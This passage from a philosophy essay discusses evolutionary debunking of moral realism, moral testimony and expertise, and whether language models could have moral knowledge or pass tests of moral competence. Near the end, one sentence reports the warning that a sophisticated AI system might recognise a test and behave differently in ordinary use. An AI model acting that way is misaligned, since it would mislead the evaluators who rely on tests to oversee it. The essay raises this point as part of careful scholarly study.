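Realists can say that evolution's influence on our moral beliefs has no relation to moral truth. In that case, evolution could have led us to true beliefs only by an amazing coincidence. A realist may reply that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and corrected them. But people reflect on some moral beliefs by relying on others. If evolution distorted them all, Street says, this is like trying to clean something with dirty tools.

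Or they can say that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks that, as a scientific hypothesis, it loses to a simpler one. On her account, moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought that they should care for their children cared for them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not the thought was true. Animals that notice predators are less likely to be eaten, but it is much harder to see how overlooking a moral truth would hurt an animal's chances of survival. Her account also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now think is a mistake. If they are right, the tracking account can't explain this tendency as a grasp of moral truth.

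Naturalists seem better placed to explain moral knowledge, because natural selection can make animals sensitive to natural facts. Street answers that we would still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, using judgements that evolution shaped.

Street takes her dilemma as a reason to reject realism, not moral knowledge. If what is valuable depends on what people value, it is no coincidence that their evolved values are roughly right. Only a realist has to worry that most of her moral beliefs are false.

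### A third factor

Some realists think that moral beliefs and moral truths match without either affecting the other, just as two clocks can show the same time because one person set them both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this a pre-established harmony. His version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection made our ancestors value things that helped them survive. If survival is good, those things tend to be good too, so the beliefs that selection encouraged tend to be true. This would hold even if selection never favoured anyone for grasping a moral truth.

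Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from pleasure and pain instead. Selection made people enjoy food, sex, friendship and seeing their children thrive, and people tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad, this process has pushed people's beliefs towards the truth. If not, many of our beliefs about value are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. But they would be false whether or not the theory of evolution were true, so Skarsaune thinks admitting this does not weaken realism.

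Street objects that such replies are "trivially question-begging". She imagines someone who learns that he believes Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth American president only because a hypnotist made him believe it. Hayes was actually the nineteenth. It would be absurd for the man to argue that the hypnotist must have led him to the truth because Hayes was the twentieth president. Realists who assume that survival is good seem to argue in much the same way, because evolution would have made them believe this whether or not it was true.

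In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova agrees that there is something suspicious about these replies but thinks Street asks for too much. Street wants a reason to trust our moral beliefs that doesn't rely on any of them. We can't give such a reason for trusting our senses either, since we can only check one sense against another. If we set aside everything we have learned from our senses, we must also set aside the theory of evolution, which Street's argument depends on. So if beliefs need that kind of support, hardly any belief is justified, and evolution poses no special problem for morality.

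In a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova presents the debunker with a dilemma. If we may rely on some of our moral beliefs, we can use them to find and correct the errors that evolution produced, as many people have tried to do with the tendency to mistreat outsiders. If we may not rely on any, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, and so no reason to think that evolution has led us away from it.

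The second half of this is less convincing than the first. Someone who learns that she got her belief from a roulette wheel with a thousand alternatives has a reason to doubt it, even if she has no idea which alternative is true. Whether evolution is like a roulette wheel depends on how many different moral outlooks it could have produced. Street thinks it could have produced very many. But the safety argument still helps realists somewhat. If no creature much like us could have evolved to think pain is good, then the belief that pain is bad is safe, provided it is true. Justin Clarke-Doane has argued that evolution might make some moral beliefs more secure in this way.

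Third-factor replies show that realism and evolution are compatible. If survival or pleasure is good, there is no great coincidence to explain. But creatures with quite different values could reply to Street in the same way. Philosophers descended from lions might assume it is good to kill a rival's cubs, note that selection made them approve of it, and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. The reply can therefore defend moral beliefs that people were already justified in holding, but it can't show that those beliefs were justified.

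If Street's argument works, it applies to all of a realist's moral beliefs, including those nobody disputes. It directly concerns only basic beliefs, such as that we should care for our children, but it extends to the others because people rely on the basic ones when they reason. Skarsaune doubts that it applies so widely. He thinks evolution influences our moral beliefs most strongly where pleasure and pain are involved. Street counts paying back harm with harm among our evolved tendencies, but Skarsaune points out that Christian ethics rejects it.

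Nora might try to use the argument against Paul alone, by saying that people support executions because they evolved to want revenge. But Paul supports them because he thinks they save lives. He could reply that her horror at killing a prisoner evolved too, in small groups where people killed face to face and nobody could count the murders that a law prevents. They would have to agree on what matters morally about punishment before they could decide which of these feelings to distrust.

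## Can moral knowledge be learned from someone else's word?

Seven judges who merely repeat their teacher's opinion count as only one judge, but if the teacher knows that her opinion is true, the seven may have learned something from her. People learn most of what they know about the world by taking someone's word for it, which philosophers call learning from testimony. For example, when a chemist tells Ruth that a compound is poisonous, Ruth can know that it is without testing it.

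It seems odd to learn morality from someone else's word. Sarah McGrath gave an example in her podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Sarah McGrath*. It isn't strange for a husband to turn left because his wife, who has the better sense of direction, tells him to. But suppose he has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine. His wife says it is wrong, so he becomes a vegetarian, and when people ask why, he answers that she told him it was wrong. Covaci (2019) raises the same puzzle about someone who believes capital punishment is wrong because a reliable moral expert says so.

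Taking a moral opinion from someone else is sometimes normal. If a history professor says that one Nazi was the worst, her students may well believe her, because she knows far more than they do about what each Nazi did. The husband, by contrast, already has all the facts his wife has, and accepts her verdict only because he thinks she is a better judge of right and wrong. McGrath calls this pure moral deference.

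### Is there anything to pass on?

Perhaps deference seems odd because there is no moral knowledge. If right and wrong depend on each person's values, the husband is like someone who decides that a dish he dislikes tastes good because his wife likes it. McGrath presented this as a problem for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If realists are right, we would expect some people to be better than others at finding the moral facts, and believing those people should be as sensible as believing physicists.

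Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that someone who thought there was no moral knowledge ought to stop making moral judgements. People who refuse to take another person's word about eating meat still make moral judgements, and they think it is important to make up their own minds.

The explanation also implies that some ordinary behaviour is odd. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a girl called Susan whose friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They say they are only teasing. Susan knows what they did and how the new girl feels about it, but she can't tell whether it is bullying, and she doesn't want to get her friends into trouble. So she asks another friend, whom we can call Maya. Maya says that it is bullying and that Susan should step in, and Susan believes her.

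Hardly anyone would find this strange, although Susan is relying on Maya's moral judgement rather than on facts only Maya has. Susan has good reason to do so. She is likely to make excuses for her friends, and knowing this doesn't tell her how far to correct for it. Maya may also be better at telling bullying from teasing, a skill Sliwa compares to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at a great many of them.

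Even some non-cognitivists can accept Susan's behaviour. Sliwa notes that Gibbard, for example, held that in the right conditions, you have some reason to accept a norm if someone else finds it credible.

### What understanding adds

Hills accepts that Maya could give Susan moral knowledge, but thinks Maya can't so easily give her moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. On Hills's account, a person who understands a verdict has six abilities. She can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the verdict from the reason and give the reason for the verdict, and she can do both in a new but similar case.

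Suppose Susan's friends hid the new girl's bag, and this was bullying because the new girl knows nobody in the class and can't make them stop. The next day they hide the bag of an old friend, who laughs and hides theirs. Then the new girl sits down with them at lunch and they all get up and leave. If Susan understands what was wrong with the first prank, she can see that the same trick was harmless when played on the old friend and that leaving the table was bullying, and she can explain why. If she only has Maya's word that the first prank was wrong, she will probably have to ask again about the other two cases.

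Maya could give her reasons along with her verdict, and Sliwa argues that people often gain understanding from testimony in this way, as they do from physics textbooks. But someone can hear a reason and still be unable to use it. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When the women around him explained why a remark was sexist, he could sometimes see it, but he couldn't work out how to apply the word to subtle new cases. People usually need practice to acquire moral understanding, as they do to learn to swim.

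Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women even when he couldn't see their reasons. This seems right, and it shows that not understanding something can be a reason to rely on testimony.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge. Sliwa argues in a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Sliwa also objects that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. For instance, a girl who was bullied at her last school might recognise bullying at once without being able to explain how.

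### Acting for the right reasons

Hills thinks understanding matters because people need it to act well. She starts from Kant's example of two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Both do the right thing, but only the first deserves moral credit. Philosophers call an action morally worthy if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A third shopkeeper might give the right change only because someone told him that he should. He isn't selfish, but he doesn't grasp what makes it right, so he can't be acting for that reason. Hills concludes that his action is right but not morally worthy. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes a phrase from her earlier work, which describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass".

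Julia Markovits disputes the claim that an action lacks moral worth if the person relied on testimony. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, even if he has no idea how it works. In the same way, Maya's advice might itself be a good reason for Susan to step in. Hills replies that this view makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the person who follows her advice lacks.

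Sliwa argues that even if Susan's action is not fully worthy, Maya's advice isn't the reason. Susan didn't know whether the pranks were bullying, so she couldn't have stepped in with full understanding. Asking someone more likely to be right was a good thing to do, and her reason, wanting to do the right thing, was a good one. Sliwa adds that it would be strange to worry about who gets full moral credit when a poor swimmer sees a child drowning and calls to a friend to jump in.

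Another worry, which Hills attributes to Robert Howell, is about character. Howell accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but thinks this knowledge may not connect with the rest of what they feel and believe. A man who believes only on a friend's word that he should help the needy may feel no inclination to help them. Hills answers that people can also care little about moral conclusions they reach by themselves, and that a true belief taken from a friend could be the first step towards caring.

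Hills and Sliwa disagree less about what Susan should do than these arguments suggest. Hills compares people who lack moral understanding to people who drink too much. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine. Some heavy drinkers should try to do the same, but others would fail and shouldn't start. Likewise, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others should find someone to tell them what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) also accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. If Susan disregards Maya, she loses a true belief without gaining any insight into bullying.

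### The case for taking advice

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people are sometimes morally required to defer because they have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. Suppose Susan judges such cases correctly six times in ten and Maya eight times in ten. Susan halves her risk of judging wrongly, from 40 percent to 20, if she follows Maya whenever they disagree. If she insists on her own judgement so that her action will be worthier, the new girl bears the extra risk.

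Hills has no objection to advice if the person who gets it thinks it over and decides for herself whether to accept it. Sliwa replies that this may be what Susan should not do, because the bias that made her ask Maya could also lead her to explain away the answer. People who rely on ordinary testimony also have to think, since nobody should simply believe a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

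If there is nothing wrong with moral testimony in general, something else must make the vegetarian husband seem odd. Sliwa suggests several possibilities. Some people in such examples are ignorant of things that everyone should know, like a man who has to ask a friend whether saving a drowning child matters more than his new suit. Others have bad motives, like someone who always asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her mother when things go wrong.

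Eating meat is different, because a thoughtful person may well be unsure about it. But it is controversial, and a friend who is generally reliable may not be reliable on that question. If the husband had married somebody equally sensible who approved of eating meat, he would have believed the opposite, so his belief is unsafe even if it is true. Sliwa compares him to the owner of a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle whether it is genuine by believing whichever expert he happens to ask.

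*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that the oddity arises because deferring to a peer is suspicious in any subject. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to ask the other whether it is raining. The husband has no apparent reason to think his wife judges these questions better than he does, whereas Susan has reasons to trust Maya over herself.

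Hills doubts that such factors explain everything, and Susan's case gives this doubt some support. When she tells her friends to stop, they will ask what they did wrong. "Maya says it's bullying" is a poor answer, even if Susan knows that Maya is right. People often have to justify their moral verdicts to the people they affect, which they seldom have to do with directions to a stadium. So even when testimony gives Susan all the knowledge she needs to act, she has a reason to want understanding as well.

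### Checking an expert

Susan can halve her risk only if Maya is the better judge, and Susan needs some way to tell whether she is. It is easy to tell which weather forecasters are better. People still score their predictions with a method Brier proposed in 1950. For each day, we take the probability the forecaster gave to rain and subtract 1 if it rained or 0 if it didn't. We square the result and average the squares over all the days. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster says 80 percent on ten days and it rains on eight of them, her score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16. Somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

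McGrath argues that nothing similar is possible in ethics, because we have no independent access to the moral facts. Suppose an adviser answers ten disputed moral questions and is 80 percent sure of each answer. Nora agrees with eight of them, and Paul disagrees with Nora on all ten questions. If we treat Nora's opinions as the facts, the adviser scores 0.16, as good as the forecaster. If we treat Paul's as the facts, she scores 0.52, much worse than somebody who always says 50 percent. To decide which score to believe, we would have to answer the ten questions ourselves.

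Qualifications don't solve the problem. Hospitals have ethics consultants, and Pierson and Gibert observe that doctors consult them much as they would a cardiologist. But people disagree about what good moral training is. McGrath, quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, thinks being raised by virtuous people who spend little time on arguments is as plausible an account of it as taking ethics courses.

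Sliwa thinks that McGrath asks for too much. Nobody chooses a doctor by checking her answers to controversial medical questions, since even specialists can't answer those with confidence. We also believe what other people say they saw, though nobody can check eyesight independently of the senses either. If the lack of an independent check were a reason to distrust Maya, it would be just as good a reason for Susan to distrust herself. Susan only needs some reason to think that Maya is reliable about bullying. For example, she might have seen Maya judge other quarrels well, including some that Susan could judge for herself because her friends weren't involved.

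This is a good answer for Susan, but it is less helpful with disputes like the one over executions. A record of good judgement on easy questions may not extend to hard ones. According to a comment on *Meteorologists are epistemically rational*, weather forecasters tend to have no skill at predicting more than about five days ahead. We can find this limit by checking forecasts against the weather that follows. Nora and Paul would both do well on easy moral questions, but nothing that happens later will show which of them has gone past the limit of his or her skill.

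McGrath herself thinks that people can gain knowledge from moral testimony, as they can from other testimony, and that the difficulty is finding out whom to believe. In her book *Moral Knowledge*, she stresses that ordinary people can know that slavery is wrong without systematic reflection. In his review of the book, David Phillips adds that they can properly draw on what others know.

### Partial checks

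People who don't know the right answer can sometimes still tell that an adviser is a poor judge, for example if her verdicts contradict each other, depend on a factual mistake or serve her own interests.

Ben Sherman proposes further checks in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. One is whether a person will seriously consider that she might be mistaken. Someone who won't may happen to be right, but if she is wrong, she will almost certainly stay wrong. Sherman thinks we can fairly use a check like this against opponents if most people who have considered it accept it, the opponents would probably accept it on reflection, and we can explain why they haven't noticed that they fail it. For example, religious believers who think doubt is sinful may never have asked whether their refusal to doubt makes them worse judges.

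Another check is whether people who first rejected a view later come to accept it. Sherman points out that nearly everybody believes in some past moral reform that most people resisted for a generation or more. This suggests that people tend to cling to familiar moral views, so resistance to a new view is weak evidence against it. If its opponents gradually accept it, and few of them change back, that counts somewhat in its favour. But Sherman notes that history is full of moral fads, which caught on for a generation and then disappeared, so we may have to wait several generations to tell a reform from a fad. It also matters, as with slavery, whether opponents changed their minds because they learned more or because they lost a war.

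We can judge advisers by how their advice turns out only where doing right tends to make life go better for the person who does it. In such cases, if people who follow Maya's advice keep their friends and have fewer regrets, she probably understands something about how to treat people. But Susan might lose all her friends by following Maya's advice to step in, and the advice could still have been correct.

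All these checks are better at exposing bad judges than at identifying good ones. Suppose a student with no opinion on executions wants someone to tell her whether they are wrong. She has good reason not to ask Sam, who won't look at the figures on deterrence. But Nora and Paul are consistent and well informed, have nothing to gain, and are willing to change their minds. If she simply believes one of them, she is in the same position as the owner of the doubtful Monet. She would do better to ask them both for their reasons.

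## When would an AI system's moral judgement count as knowledge?

The student who has no opinion on executions might ask a language model instead of Nora or Paul. Whether she can learn from its answer depends partly on whether the model knows anything about right and wrong. An easier case shows what that would take. Leo has a key to his neighbour's flat so he can water her plants while she is away. One evening he reads her private letters. The student asks a model whether this was wrong, and it answers that it was.

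If Nora gave this answer, she would know that Leo acted wrongly as long as she believed it, it was true, she had good grounds for it and she was not right by luck. We can apply the same conditions to the model. Almost everyone thinks the answer is true. Whether the model meets the other conditions depends on how it produced the answer, which the student can't tell from the answer alone.

### Three systems that give the same verdict

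Suppose she puts the question to three systems, which we can call Copybook, Pollster and Weigher. All of them answer that Leo acted wrongly.

Copybook's training text happened to contain this story and the answer, and Copybook repeats the stored answer. Pollster estimates what most of the people who wrote its training text would think of the story, and answers accordingly. Weigher identifies what counts for and against Leo's act, for example that the letters were private and that his neighbour trusted him with the key, and bases its answer on them.

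The student then changes the story so that the neighbour has asked Leo to read her letters and ring her about anything urgent. Weigher now answers that Leo did nothing wrong. Pollster gives the same answer, because most people think permission makes the difference. Copybook still answers that he did wrong, because the new story is similar enough to the old one to retrieve the same stored answer.

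Memorised answers can be knowledge. A child who has memorised that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius knows that it does. But if she would have given the same figure for any liquid, she was lucky that her teacher asked about water. Copybook was similarly lucky that the student's first story didn't mention permission. Its stored answer also has few of the effects that a belief would have. If Nora believes that Leo acted wrongly, she will probably advise a friend not to read a flatmate's emails, but Copybook's answer about Leo has no effect on the advice it gives about emails.

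Pollster has something more like a belief, but it may only be a belief about what people think. R. M. Hare noticed that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, calling an act wrong when they mean only that others call it wrong. If Pollster instead treats common opinion as a guide to what really is wrong, it is more like someone who learns from testimony. Its answers are then well founded where common opinion is reliable, as it seems to be about private letters. But if all its training text had come from slaveholders, it would have approved of slavery. Real models seem to behave somewhat like Pollster, since *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that they tend to approximate majority opinion.

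Weigher's answer about Leo is well founded, and it isn't lucky, because Weigher would have answered differently if the neighbour had given permission. But a system that responds to reasons has knowledge only if they are the right reasons and it gives them the right weight. Suppose Weigher condemns executions because it gives great weight to whether the state kills on purpose. Nora will think this verdict is well founded and Paul will not, just as they disagree about Nora's own verdict.

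The table shows how far each system meets the conditions when it condemns Leo in the original story.

| Condition | Copybook | Pollster | Weigher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that works like a moral belief | No, because the stored answer has almost no effect on its other answers | Doubtful, because it may only have a belief about what people think | Yes, if a belief is whatever plays the right part in guiding answers and actions |
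| True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well founded | Only in so far as the writer of the stored answer judged well | Yes, because common opinion is reliable here | Yes |
| Right by more than luck | No, because a small change to the story would have made it wrong | Yes, but not on questions where common opinion could easily be mistaken | Yes |

### Does a language model make judgements?

Philosophers disagree about whether present language models are anything like Weigher. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets three requirements for an AI system to have an ethics of its own. It must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes working out for itself which principles to follow. It must have moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right by those principles. And it must be capable of moral reflection, which means revising its principles when it finds that they conflict.

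Lu thinks present models meet none of these requirements. They produce apparent moral judgements by predicting the next token, or fragment of text, without deriving any principles. A model that refuses to help with a crime is following constraints that engineers imposed, much as a driverless car avoids pedestrians because it is programmed to. Lu's example of a system without reflection is a military drone that learns in simulations not to kill medics. The drone has learned how to earn more reward but hasn't revised a moral view.

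These requirements are stricter than the ones we apply to people. A six-year-old can know that it is wrong to hit her brother without deriving any principles, and Susan can learn from Maya that a prank was bullying. Lu's test is meant to show when a system's ethics is its own and not its designers', so a system could fail it and still know that Leo acted wrongly.

His point about tokens is also weaker than it looks. Lu compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched huge numbers of moves and scored them with rules that people had written. AlphaGo, which later beat the best players of the board game Go, learned its strategies partly by playing against itself, and professionals began to study its moves. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo has some insight into Go, even though it only ever picks the move that most raises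 its chance of winning. But if that doesn't rule out insight into Go, only predicting the next token shouldn't rule out moral reasoning. The AI systems that supplied key ideas for new results in Banach space theory presumably produced those ideas token by token.

However, the comparison with Go is limited, because nobody could check a system's strange new moral principle by counting wins. AlphaGo's strangest moves impressed professionals because AlphaGo won.

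Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a conclusion like Lu's about the systems that existed in January 2025. She considers two accounts of beliefs and other mental states. Interpretivists think a system has mental states if treating it as though it does is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour, while representationalists think it must have the right kind of internal representations. Semler argues that the systems had no mental states on either account and lacked moral understanding. But she doesn't think a moral agent has to be conscious, so she allows that a later system could be one.

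Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that a system can behave as a moral agent would without being one, according to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*. Critics of Kant complain that his rules ignore context, such as whether a promise was made under duress. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgement to take account of context, and that the design of language models lets them do something similar. She compares the models to children, who copy honest adults before they are fully formed moral agents. This seems a fair account of how a system could act well without moral knowledge. But children who start by copying honesty usually come to see why it matters, so learning by imitation doesn't show that a system still only imitates.

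Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Persons*, claiming that the most advanced language models "already exhibit considerable normative competence". They say these models can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases and combine them into a reasoned verdict, and that they do so more consistently than most people when the wording changes. They also say models can govern their behaviour by a long document about values, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They don't conclude that any present system is a person, or even that it clearly has a sense of justice.

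Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also suggest what it would mean for a system without feelings to act from a principle and not merely in accordance with it. A citizen who obeys just laws only while it suits her will stop when circumstances change, whereas someone who acts from a principle will keep to it even when she would gain by breaking it. They argue that a system could be reliable in this way whether or not it feels anything. This test distinguishes commitment from opportunism, but it doesn't distinguish Weigher from Pollster, because Pollster has nothing to gain from Leo's letters and will go on condemning people like him for as long as most people do.

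Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, sets the question aside. He assumes that language models have no moral agency or real understanding, and asks when it would be responsible to use one anyway, for example to drive a public bus. His ten criteria mostly concern observable behaviour, such as whether a system's outputs agree with widely accepted principles, whether it responds to context, whether it resists the biases in its training data and whether people can correct it. The system must also be able to justify its decisions, but Brophy accepts reasons it constructs afterwards, as long as they are good.

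That standard isn't enough for knowledge, though it may be sensible for buses. If Nora condemns executions only because she dislikes the people who support them, her belief is badly founded even if she can give excellent arguments for it. The same is true of a system's verdict if the system reaches it in some other way and generates good reasons for it afterwards.

### Performance and competence

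Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for finding out whether models have moral competence, which means giving morally acceptable answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. They distinguish this from moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers for whatever reason. The distinction matters when people rely on a model for decisions such as how to allocate organ transplants, an example given by UAB, the university of co-author Joshua May. A model's good answers to past cases are weak evidence of how it will handle new ones unless it gave those answers for the right reasons.

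The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Copybook could have memorised both the verdict and a good explanation of why people's letters are private. We can guard against this by changing the story in ways that training texts are unlikely to contain, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

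We also need to check that Weigher's verdict stays the same when it should. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to test whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features when researchers change morally irrelevant details. This avoids using another language model to judge whether each answer is right, which would help only if that model were already competent. We need both kinds of test to distinguish Weigher from a system that condemns everybody, whose verdicts would never change, and from one that answers at random, whose verdicts would often change when the reasons did.

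Another problem is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. It might matter whether Leo's neighbour gave him permission, whether she felt able to refuse, whether he thought she was in danger and whether he could have phoned her instead. If ten such features can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 versions of the story. A model could treat each feature correctly on its own and still go wrong when they are combined. For example, permission counts for less if the neighbour gave it under pressure.

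The remaining problem for Haas and colleagues is moral pluralism. People around the world with different moral outlooks use the same models, so a test can't simply mark answers against one community's opinions. Some of these differences are easy to handle. In a family whose members all open one another's post, Leo's sister could read his letters without wronging him, and a good judge anywhere could see why. Disagreement about executions is harder to handle. If realists are right, at most one of Nora's and Paul's verdicts is true, so if a test accepts both as competent, a system could pass it without knowing whether executions are wrong.

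*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) responds to pluralism by proposing to measure a system's moral competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with a human, and to do this before anyone decides which values the system should have. Such a test could expose an incoherent system. But coherence doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, because Hare's fanatic is coherent and most of us don't think he knows that debtors deserve to suffer.

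### What different views of ethics imply

Whether a system without feelings can make a moral judgement depends on what moral judgements are. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, looked for the view that would demand the least from an engineer who wanted to build a system that makes them. They made three choices:

- Cognitivism, because software can already process sentences, whereas it is hard to say how anyone could give it the felt quality of fear or happiness.
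- Externalism, the view that someone can judge an act wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. Externalists think that psychopaths who can tell right from wrong make real moral judgements and just don't care about them.
- Antirealism, because the system then doesn't have to detect moral facts.

The familiar view closest to this combination is fictionalism, a kind of error theory on which moral claims are false but we have practical reasons to keep making them. On this view, a system could easily judge that Leo acted wrongly, but it could not know it. A realist can avoid this result and still accept the first two choices. If moral judgements are beliefs that need not motivate anyone, a system could make them whether or not it was good at finding the moral facts.

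Realists would still have to explain how a system could find those facts. Language models learn from what people have written, and usually also from human ratings of their answers. If the raters had preferred the opposite verdict on Leo, the model would probably have learned to give it. Street's dilemma applies to models indirectly, because any distortion that evolution caused in people's moral beliefs can pass into the training text. A realist who thinks human moral knowledge survives her argument can say that a model's knowledge might survive it too. Frank and Klincewicz suggest that a system might avoid some human distortions, such as people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

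Expressivists disagree about systems without feelings. On Ayer's view, such a system cannot make moral judgements. Lu thinks that theories based on emotion or desire fit AI badly, since a system might have neither. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that some philosophers think desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about. On that account, a system that reliably avoided invading people's privacy might desire to respect it without feeling anything.

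Gibbard's version looks even more promising, because planning partly consists of ruling out options, and software can do that. But his full account of "wrong" involves guilt and anger. He allows plans for situations the planner will never face, such as Caesar's, so perhaps a system could have a plan for when to feel guilty without ever feeling guilty. Still, Nora can imagine being Caesar and deciding what to do, and it is unclear whether a system that cannot feel guilt could do anything similar with Leo's situation. Even if it could, an expressivist who says that the system knows Leo acted wrongly is partly endorsing its verdict, just as she is when she says that Nora knows it.

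Pollster has its strongest claim to moral knowledge under relativism. If Leo acted wrongly because the standards of his society forbid what he did, then a system that reliably reports those standards is reporting what makes his act wrong. Its main problem would be that its training text comes from many societies, so the average of their opinions might match nobody's standards. If truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses a claim, Nora and Paul could disagree about whether a model knows that executions are wrong, and each could be right by his or her own standards. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, compare an AI adviser built on antirealist assumptions to an automated food critic, and wonder why anyone would need one.

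If error theory is true, Copybook, Pollster and Weigher are all mistaken about Leo. They could still know related facts, for example that most people would condemn him or that a certain moral theory implies that he acted wrongly.

### Whether a system knows and whether anyone can tell

Even if realism is true and Weigher knows that Leo acted wrongly, the student may have no good reason to think that it knows, because she has only seen an answer that Copybook would also have given. If reliabilists are right, a system could have moral knowledge without anyone, including the engineers who built it, being able to tell. Conversely, if Copybook's training text included every version of the story that the student tried, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had moral knowledge.

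The quality of a model's prose is poor evidence for or against its having a mind. Until recently, only people could produce long, sensible and original answers on almost any subject, so we are used to treating such answers as signs of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They claim that the impression of a mind can be much stronger than the evidence for it, but not that everyone who attributes a mind to a model is mistaken.

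Controlled changes to a case give better evidence, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers can test software this way more freely than they could test a person. For example, they can put the same system in a majority and then in a minority, and see whether it still accepts the same rules for voting. Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity to find out which considerations lead to its verdict. This matters because, as Brophy notes, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. However, research on the inner workings of models is at an early stage, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use.

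The student could expose Copybook with one well-chosen change to the story. Telling Weigher from Pollster is much harder, because they give the same answer whenever most people judge correctly. They give different answers when most people are mistaken, but the student can recognise such a question only if she already knows the right answer, or at least has good reason to accept it.

Slavery might work as a test case. Engineers could train a system only on text from a slaveholding society, including what enslaved people said about their own lives. If the system condemned slavery anyway, and researchers could show that the testimony of enslaved people had led it to do so, it would look more like Weigher than Pollster. The engineers would be relying on their own belief that slavery is wrong to interpret the result, but they are entitled to rely on it.

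No such test is available for executions. Frank and Klincewicz considered how anyone could verify a "moral microscope", a system that detects moral facts. They concluded that we could only compare its answers with our other values, principles and verdicts, as in reflective equilibrium, which leaves it unclear why we should trust it over our own careful conclusions. The same difficulty arises with human advisers. It is part of why people readily accept that experts exist in most fields but argue about whether there are any in ethics, as Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) observe in *Artificial moral experts*.

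A student can ask a model for the best arguments about capital punishment and assess them herself. She doesn't need to find out first whether the model has moral knowledge, because an argument can be sound even if the model memorised it.

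## What do tests of AI systems' moral judgement show?

Researchers can check a language model's arithmetic against the right answers, but they have no list of right answers about executions that Nora and Paul would both accept, so they have to grade something other than truth. Most tests score how far a model's verdicts agree with people's, how good its reasoning is, or whether its verdicts are consistent. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference, such as the opinions of a crowd or of experts, and 41 percent checked consistency. Only 15 percent assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds even if it differed from the reference.

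A system can agree with people without being a good judge. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a system to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, and so repeats their common mistakes, such as thinking that multiplication always makes a number larger. Pollster, which answers as most people would, would score perfectly on agreement. That score would count as evidence for its verdicts only on questions where most people are right.

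Grading the reasoning has a different weakness. A model can give excellent reasons that had no influence on its verdict, and graders may be responding to how well it writes.

Testing for consistency can expose a mistake without an answer key. If a model condemns Leo for reading his neighbour's letters but excuses him when only the wording of the story changes, one verdict must be false. But consistent verdicts can all be false, or may not be judgements at all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) asked models whether the person telling a story was at fault. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, gave almost the same answer whatever the story said.

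Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to grade AI systems on reasonableness and consistency, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. This seems a sensible standard for a product used by people with very different outlooks, but Nora's and Paul's verdicts on executions would both pass.

### A model and a newspaper ethicist

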